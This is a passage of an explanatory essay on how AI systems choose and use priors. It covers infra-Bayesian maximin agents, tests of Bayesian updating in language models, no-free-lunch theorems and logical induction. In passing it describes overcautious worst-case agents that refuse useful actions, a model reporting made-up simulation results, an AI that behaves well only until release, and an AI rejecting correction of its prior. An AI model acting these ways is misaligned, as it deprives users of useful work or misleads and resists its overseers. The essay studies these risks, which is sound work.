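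Updating each prior in a set by Bayes' theorem can make a maximin agent abandon its own plan. Suppose an AI runs a farm and has two theories about the climate, but assigns no probabilities to them. On both theories, half of all years are wet. In a wet year, the farm earns 100 on theory A and nothing on theory B. In a dry year, the AI can plant a new crop, which loses 10 on theory A and gains 10 on theory B.

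| Plan made before the year starts | Expected value on theory A | Expected value on theory B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant the new crop if the year is dry | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Never plant it | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The AI plans to plant, but then the year turns out dry. If it now considers only dry years, the worst case is −10 for planting and 0 for not planting, so it decides not to plant, even though its original plan already accounted for dry weather.

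The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping the expected value, under each theory, of the possibilities that didn't happen. For the wet half of the plan, that value is 50 under theory A and 0 under theory B. Planting still has a worst case of 5, so the AI keeps to its plan, and people who approved the plan in advance would get what they approved. The drawback is that money the farm might have earned in a wet year affects what the AI does in a dry one, which a farmer might find strange.

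*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first learning agent of this kind, built for small problems. In one experiment, an agent chooses between two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm is better, but assumes the worst about whether the world is risky.

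| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior and far better than one with a terrible prior. In the mostly safe worlds, its regret is about 100 times the Bayesian agent's, the equivalent of choosing the poorer arm 99 times.

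The comparison makes the Bayesian approach look more fragile than it is. The regret figures imply that one arm pays 0.4 more per pull than the other in a safe world, but has a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull in a risky world, for an average loss of 10. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm this was would therefore avoid it whenever its credence in a risky world was above 4%. Designers could have prevented most of the catastrophes with a moderately cautious prior, even an inaccurate one.

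### When every action looks dangerous

Critics say that worst-case rules can forbid everything useful, because almost any action ends in disaster on some theory. If the AI's set of theories includes one on which watering a plant triggers an unknown and disastrous chemical reaction, the AI won't water the plant. Doing nothing could also be disastrous on some theory, and if every option has the same terrible worst case, the maximin rule gives no guidance.

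There is evidence that too much caution causes problems in practice. The exploding-bandit guardrail blocked nearly everything at low values of α, and Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 finding by Gaskett that extreme pessimism did more harm than good in learning agents. Abstaining isn't always safe either. In the Scientist AI safety case, Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the conservative choice, and they say that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis.

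One remedy is to give the agent a mentor, as Cohen and Hutter do. Each time the mentor waters a plant without incident, the agent gives less weight to theories in which watering is fatal, until it no longer counts them as plausible. In this way the agent comes to match its mentor. The method works well for ordinary tasks, but it can't show the agent that an action is safe if the mentor has never dared to try it.

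*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) penalises vague predictions. The learner predicts a set of possible outcomes, and is wrong if the set leaves out what happens or includes anything that the true hypothesis rules out. For a parked car, the set should allow for the driver pressing the accelerator, but not for the car reaching the next town in a second. Depending on the class of hypotheses, the smallest possible number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly as the square root of the number of predictions, or grows in proportion to the number of predictions. In the first two cases, the learner can't keep its mistakes that low by always predicting that anything might happen.

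Appel and Kosoy also note that an AI with low regret takes advantage of a friendly environment. Such an environment usually satisfies many hypotheses, and the AI's average reward comes close to or exceeds the best guarantee that any of them offers. If the robot's class includes the hypothesis that people in the house never obstruct it, and they never do, the robot will eventually work about as well as that hypothesis allows. Without that hypothesis in its class, the robot may remain overly cautious.

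These replies answer the claim that a worst-case AI must be useless, but they depend on the boundaries of the AI's set, which can matter more than the weights in an ordinary prior. Suppose the water company's AI's set runs from 1% to 4%. Its worst case for adding the compound is 1.6, so it goes ahead. If a designer adds a single theory that puts the risk at 5%, the worst case becomes −0.5 and the AI refuses. A Bayesian AI with a credence of 2% would barely change its estimate if it gave the same theory a weight of 1%.

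Designers still have to choose a set of priors, a threshold such as α or β, or a class of hypotheses before the AI starts to learn, when evidence can't settle the choice. But a range may be easier to choose than an exact figure, because designers can decide whether they would rather risk making it too wide, which would deprive people of some benefits, or too narrow, which would expose them to danger. Widening the range also makes an AI more careful without making it overestimate the probability of harm.

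## Whether an AI needs a Bayesian foundation at all

Even the cautious designs that reason from a set of priors need someone to write those priors down. Nobody does this for today's leading AI systems, which are neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train them by repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the network predicts text more accurately or earns more reward. The code contains no explicit prior and doesn't apply Bayes' theorem, so a critic might think that the problem of priors applies only to a kind of AI that nobody builds any more.

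### Do language models update like Bayesians?

A language model can learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Several researchers had proposed that this in-context learning is approximately Bayesian. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested the idea using a property that every Bayesian reasoner has when the order of the data doesn't matter.

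Suppose a Bayesian starts out treating every bias of a coin as equally likely, then sees 35 heads in 50 tosses. Its credence that the next toss will land heads is 36/52, or 69.2%. It then invents one more toss, with a 69.2% chance of heads, and adds it to the data. If the invented toss is heads, its credence rises to 69.8%, and if it is tails, its credence falls to 67.9%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 69.2%. This is called the martingale property, and it means that nobody should expect to learn anything from data they made up.

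Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial. To decide whether the trial is worth finishing, the company has a language model fill in the remaining results many times. If the model lacks the martingale property, its forecast can depend on whether it fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first, even though the order is arbitrary.

In one experiment, the models saw 50 simulated coin tosses and continued the sequence. Over the next 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Over 100 tosses, departures were more common. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The long sequences are weaker evidence than the short ones, because a model with a 1% chance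 of error at each step has a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 steps. These models are also several generations old. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) continues this line of work by tracking how a model's credences change as it reads its own outputs.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how well language models learn what a user wants. The models acted as booking assistants for 624 simulated users. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. The researchers compared the models with a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which treated every possible set of preferences as equally likely at the start and updated exactly by Bayes' rule. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

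| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, as released | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma trained on the correct choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma trained on the Bayesian Assistant's choices | 57% | 76% |
| Human participants (48 of the users) | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Before the researchers trained it, Gemma learned nothing from the last four rounds. Oddly, it learned more by imitating the Bayesian Assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds, than by imitating an assistant that was always right. The skill also carried over to tasks outside the training, with Gemma's final accuracy rising from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on web shopping.

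The results changed when 500 real people replaced the simulated users. The models as released did well from the first round, apparently because they started with a prior that people prefer cheap flights, but they didn't improve. The Bayesian Assistant's prior made a preference for expensive flights as likely as one for cheap flights, and its model assumed that people choose consistently. The networks trained to imitate it did better than it did, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to the networks' tolerance of inconsistent choices. The Bayesian Assistant updated exactly and the networks only approximately, but it did worse because its model of people was less accurate.

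Newer models can do the updating almost perfectly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models invented proteins to classify, along with a prior over eight classes and the probability of every experimental result. Models that had to answer at once had final success rates at least 30% short of an exact Bayesian program's. When the models could reason step by step first, their posteriors were nearly exact, and one model matched the program throughout.

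A harder version had no formula for the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and it sometimes reported made-up results. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the Bayesian program.

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models' probabilities left them open to Dutch books. For example, a model is exploitable if it is more confident that a film will score at least 95% with critics than that it will score at least 90%. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, most models gave exploitable answers more than half the time. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4.

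A current model can be coherent within each conversation but incoherent across conversations, so it has no single prior. Two copies of a medical AI might put the same patient's risk at 3% and 8% without either making a mistake in its own conversation. The protein experiment shows that models can calculate a posterior when they are given a prior. It doesn't address the dispute about Bayesian foundations, which has always been about which prior to start with.

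### Where a trained network keeps its prior

A network that makes predictions must in effect favour some hypotheses over others, even if nobody chose which. In *Everything Is Prediction*, Polson, Sokolov and Soyer (2026) argue that much of modern machine learning is Bayesian inference by other means, and they look for where each method's prior "hides". The prior may be in the training text, the simulated data, or a penalty that developers add to keep the weights small. For instance, penalising the squares of the weights gives the same result as choosing the most probable weights given the data and a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. They say trained models match Bayesian inference only approximately.

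The mix of examples in a network's training data can act as a prior. Suppose developers train a network to predict coin tosses, and half of the training coins are fair while the rest land heads 80% of the time. To make the best predictions on average, the network has to give heads a probability of 76% after seeing eight heads in ten tosses. If 99% of the training coins were fair, the best prediction after the same ten tosses would be 52%. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* explains in-context learning in this way: the Bayesian predictor has the lowest average error across the training tasks, so training for low error pushes a network towards it.

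This kind of prior can also cause errors in tasks where it should be irrelevant. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* applies Bayes' rule to tasks with only one right answer, such as decoding a message in which every letter has moved 13 places along the alphabet. Suppose the right answer is a sentence 1,000 times rarer in ordinary text than a similar wrong one. A perfect decoder would give the wrong sentence a likelihood of zero, so how common it is wouldn't matter. But if the model decodes imperfectly, and the likelihood favours the right sentence by only 500 to 1, the wrong one comes out twice as probable.

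The design of the network matters too. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that GPT-3 was exponentially more likely to produce number sequences with short formulas than sequences with long ones. Untrained language models with random weights also favoured sequences with short formulas. They also turned tables about subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. Even on these images, the networks favoured the correct labels over random ones.

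This looks like a rough version of Solomonoff's preference for short programs, with the network's architecture in place of the universal machine. It has the same weakness, because what counts as simple depends on the architecture. It also doesn't help with Armstrong and Mindermann's result that simplicity can't separate a person's values from their mistakes.

A trained network's prior has a great advantage over a prior derived from ignorance because it comes from an enormous amount of evidence. This is why the released models' priors already reflected people's preference for cheap flights. But no one can read a trained network's prior. Developers find out what it contains by testing, and they can only test what they think of. An AI that behaves well and an AI that behaves well only until its developers release it both fit everything the developers see during training, just as green and grue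 both fit every emerald examined before the date. If training favours the first AI, the reason must be some bias in the network or the training method. With its Scientist AI, LawZero tries to remove some of this obscurity by training a network to match the posterior from a stated prior.

### No free lunch

Defenders of Bayesian reasoning can reply that every learner depends on assumptions it didn't get from the data, and that Bayesians merely make theirs explicit. The best support for this reply comes from the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s.

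*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with a simple example. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time whether it will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on previous mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method gets all three days right in exactly one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in one. Averaged over the eight histories, expecting tomorrow to be like today therefore works no better than expecting the opposite.

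The general theorem concerns a learner that has seen the correct labels for some cases and must label the others as one of two kinds. If every possible way of labelling the cases is equally likely, then for any learner

expected share of errors on unseen cases = 1/2

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that the theorems imply that cross-validation and anti-cross-validation perform equally well on average over all possible problems. Scientists often use cross-validation to choose between methods, holding back some data and picking the method that predicts them best. Anti-cross-validation picks the method that predicts them worst.

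No one would use anti-cross-validation, so something must be wrong with treating all possible problems alike. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. It is the prior of the reasoner who considered every sequence of black and white ravens equally likely and, after seeing a hundred black ones, still gave the next raven a 50% chance of being black. Wolpert replies that he never recommended the equal weighting and used it only as a tool. He adds that rejecting it doesn't tell anyone which method to use, because as many alternative weightings favour anti-cross-validation as favour cross-validation. But that argument gives equal weight to all the weightings, so the same objection applies to it.

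A weaker claim still holds without any weighting. For any method that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Putnam's proof against computable rules of prediction has the same form. A critic therefore can't escape the problem of priors by switching to a learner without assumptions. But the claim doesn't imply that all assumptions are equally good, or that a prior is the best way to express them.

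Goldblum and colleagues think that real-world data favour an assumption of simplicity strongly over the alternatives. At most about one in 500 random strings of digits can be shortened by ten bits or more, yet real datasets from many fields can be compressed a great deal. A learner with a bias towards simplicity should therefore do well on most problems that people care about. Wolpert objects that arguments of this type just assume a particular prior. Logically, he is right, because the compressibility of past data is evidence about future data only if the future resembles the past.

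Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest a different way out. Many standard methods take both data and a model that the user picks for the problem, and we can fairly judge such a method by how well it does relative to that model. A hospital statistician who knows how patients recover can pick a sensible model of readmissions without showing that the universe is simple. This is a good account of how people use statistics, but it fits a general-purpose AI less well because the AI chooses its own model for each problem. Taken as a whole, the AI is a method that works from data alone, so the weaker theorem applies to it.

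### Judging a prior with the mind one has

Yudkowsky faced this regress in a 2008 essay, *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. The sun has risen on thousands of days, but that is a reason to expect it to rise tomorrow only if the future will be like the past. One can defend that assumption by appealing to Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest theory that fits the evidence, but the obvious argument for the razor is that it has worked before.

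Yudkowsky answers that nobody can justify a way of reasoning to a mind that accepts nothing, and that people have to examine their reasoning with the reasoning they have. He says they should ask whether Occam's razor still looks sensible given everything they know about the world and the brain, while using Occam's razor to answer. This is circular, but a person who does it honestly may find and fix faults in their reasoning. Yudkowsky admits that other minds can defend their own methods in a circular way. He imagines creatures who believe that whatever has happened often is less likely to happen again. When asked why they keep a method that always fails, they cite its past failures as a reason to expect it to work next time.

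People can probably accept this, since they have no other option and their starting point has served them fairly well. The creatures are the important part of the essay for AI, because an AI with a terrible prior could sincerely examine itself and approve of what it found. Its approval is therefore no evidence that the prior is good, and the designers have to judge the prior themselves.

### Priors as a measure of what one cares about

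The computer engineer Wei Dai has suggested that a prior may not be entirely a matter of belief. Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* lists several accounts of what the probabilities of possible worlds could be. They might measure how likely each world is to be the real one, but before any observation there seems to be no reason to favour one over another. They might measure how real each world is, but the degrees of reality seem arbitrary. On the last account, all possible worlds are real and the probabilities represent how much one cares about each.

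This is less strange than it sounds, because an agent that maximises expected utility only ever uses the product of a world's probability and the value of what happens there. Suppose an AI can build a northern sea wall, which would save 10 lives if world A is real, or a southern one, which would save 60 if world B is real:

| | Credence in A | Credence in B | Value of a life in A | Value of a life in B | Northern wall | Southern wall |
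|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 90% | 10% | 1 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Second AI | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 9 | 6 |

Both AIs build the northern wall. They will also agree on every later choice, because new evidence multiplies their weights for each world by the same factors. Nobody could tell from their behaviour which has unusual beliefs and which has unusual values.

This matters for loading human values into an AI, because the natural plan of learning the values from people and letting engineers choose the prior can go wrong. If a machine had the first AI's values and the second AI's credences, the northern wall would be worth 5 and the southern wall 30, so the machine would make the opposite choice. On Dai's last account, people have to supply the prior as well. A simplicity prior then looks like an odd moral view, because it implies that a person in a world that takes 20 more bits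 to describe counts for about a millionth as much.

Dai notes that people are allowed arbitrary values in a way they aren't allowed arbitrary beliefs, so treating priors as values makes the problem of priors somewhat less serious. But it also adds another hard problem to the unsolved ones about values. The account seems wrong for everyday questions, since a patient can't make cancer less likely by caring less about the worlds in which he has it. It is most plausible for questions that no evidence could settle, such as how much weight to give universes we could never observe.

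### Objections to the framework as a whole

Some critics think the Bayesian framework has problems whatever prior is chosen. In *Against strong bayesianism*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power is a poor guide to real ones, because much of intelligence is coping with limits. Ngo has also objected that Bayesians give credences to claims being exactly true, while most useful theories are only roughly true. Newton's theory of gravity is false, so a Bayesian should give it a credence close to zero, yet engineers rightly use it to plan space flights.

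A Bayesian can answer the second point by giving a high credence to the claim that Newton's equations will be accurate enough for this flight. That works, though someone has to decide which claims of this sort are worth considering. On the first point, the recent experimental evidence is mixed. The models that Filbry and colleagues tested became good at Bayesian calculation through general training in reasoning, without a Bayesian design, which is roughly what Ngo would expect. But the closer their credences came to the exact posterior, the better they generally did at choosing experiments, and Gemma improved by imitating a Bayesian program. The Bayesian ideal seems useful for measuring and teaching reasoners that fall short of it, even if it doesn't show how to build them.

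Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper hold that science grows when people invent bold theories and then try to refute them. Bayes' theorem redistributes credence among existing hypotheses but doesn't explain where new ones come from. It also seems to favor cautious theories, because a theory can never be more probable than any part of it, yet scientists prize theories with a great deal of content.

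The point about timidity is easier to answer, since a scientist can think a theory improbable and still consider it the most worth testing. The missing hypotheses are a real gap. A reasoner could set aside 1% for "something nobody has thought of", but it couldn't update that figure properly, because an unknown theory gives no definite likelihood to the evidence. Filbry and colleagues encountered this problem when their models played Twenty Questions with no fixed list of animals. The models had to drop some candidates and invent others in every round, which the researchers call a necessary departure from strict Bayesian updating.

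Solomonoff's prior avoids the gap by including every computable hypothesis from the start, though no machine can compute it. Even that list of hypotheses may be too short. *Probabilities are not the right concept* discusses another of Dai's ideas, in which trustworthy aliens say they have a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether a given program will ever stop. No computable universe contains such a device, so a prior over computable universes gives their claim a probability of zero.

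Popper's method also has a difficulty when someone has to choose which hypothesis to act on. The hypothesis that emeralds are grue has survived every test that the hypothesis that they are green has survived. To rely on the green hypothesis, a Popperian needs a reason to prefer it, such as that it offers a better explanation, and this preference functions as a prior. An AI built on conjecture and refutation would need such a preference too.

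### Logical omniscience and logical induction

Standard probability theory also assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, give the example of a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. Someone might know every detail of the machine and still not have worked out which chute the ball will come out of. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because the answer follows from what the person already knows. An AI that predicts what software will do constantly faces the same problem.

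An obvious fix is to give credences to unproved mathematical statements as well, but then the AI needs a prior over them. Soares and Fallenstein reported in 2014 that nobody had found a satisfactory one. Hutter and colleagues had defined a prior with attractive properties, but two other researchers then proved that no computer could even approximate it.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, published an answer called logical induction. It works like a market in which the traders are simple, fast computer programs. For each mathematical statement, they can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement turns out to be true, and the ticket's price is the system's credence. Every day the system sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited money over time while risking only a limited amount.

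This relaxes the Dutch book standard, because a logical inductor may make mistakes as long as no fast program can exploit them forever. It follows that if a fast program can detect a pattern among true statements, the prices come to reflect it, often long before anyone proves the statements. If the distant digits of pi have no pattern that a fast program can find, the system learns to give each possible digit a credence of about 10%. The requirement also ensures that its credences obey the laws of probability in the long run.

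Logical induction is a strong reply to the claim that probability can't describe reasoners with limited computing power. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees concern the long run, so its probabilities could be badly wrong at any particular time. It sets those probabilities through a market of simulated traders. Traders earlier on an arbitrary list start with more money, so their budgets effectively act as a prior.

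### Which questions the AI can answer for itself

Perhaps designers needn't settle any of this. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that a design only has to be close enough, because an AI with sound fundamentals would notice its remaining faults and gradually repair them. Christiano argued similarly that people can build human-level AI before they have settled decision theory. He also thought that capable AIs could take over the problem of improving themselves safely.

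Soares and Fallenstein, who were then at MIRI, agree that AIs can take over much of the work. An automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision was poor at first, because better vision would help it with almost any goal. But programmers can't safely ask an AI to design AIs that accept correction if that AI has reasons to deceive them. Soares and Fallenstein also think it is risky to delegate a task before understanding exactly what the task is, and they give Bayesian inference as an example. Since people know what an ideal Bayesian would do, they could ask an AI for better and better approximations. Before anyone understood probability theory, they could only have asked for "good ways to revise how confident you are", with no clear standard for judging the result.

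They compare the situation to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because a position doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play by searching a tree of possible moves. Searching the whole tree would have been far too slow to be practical, but his description made clear what faster methods were meant to approximate.

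Whether an AI can repair its own foundations depends on what is wrong with them. Plenty of evidence will make up for a moderately bad prior, but not for one that rules out the truth. Between these extremes, an AI has to use its old prior to judge any new one. The AI that was almost certain its microbe was harmless decided that a full set of trials wasn't worth running. It would also reject a more cautious prior, because that prior would make it run those trials. Someone else would have to correct the prior, and the AI would have to accept the correction.

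The experiments of 2026 support one side of this dispute on calculating posteriors and the other on choosing priors. Language models can now calculate posteriors, including difficult ones that require them to write their own simulations. This is close to the task that Soares and Fallenstein thought people could hand over, and Filbry and colleagues could tell that the models did it well because they had the correct answers for comparison. No such answers are available for priors. If an AI proposed a new prior, its designers would have to assess it using the priors they already have, and they might find a persuasive argument for a bad prior hard to distinguish from a good argument.
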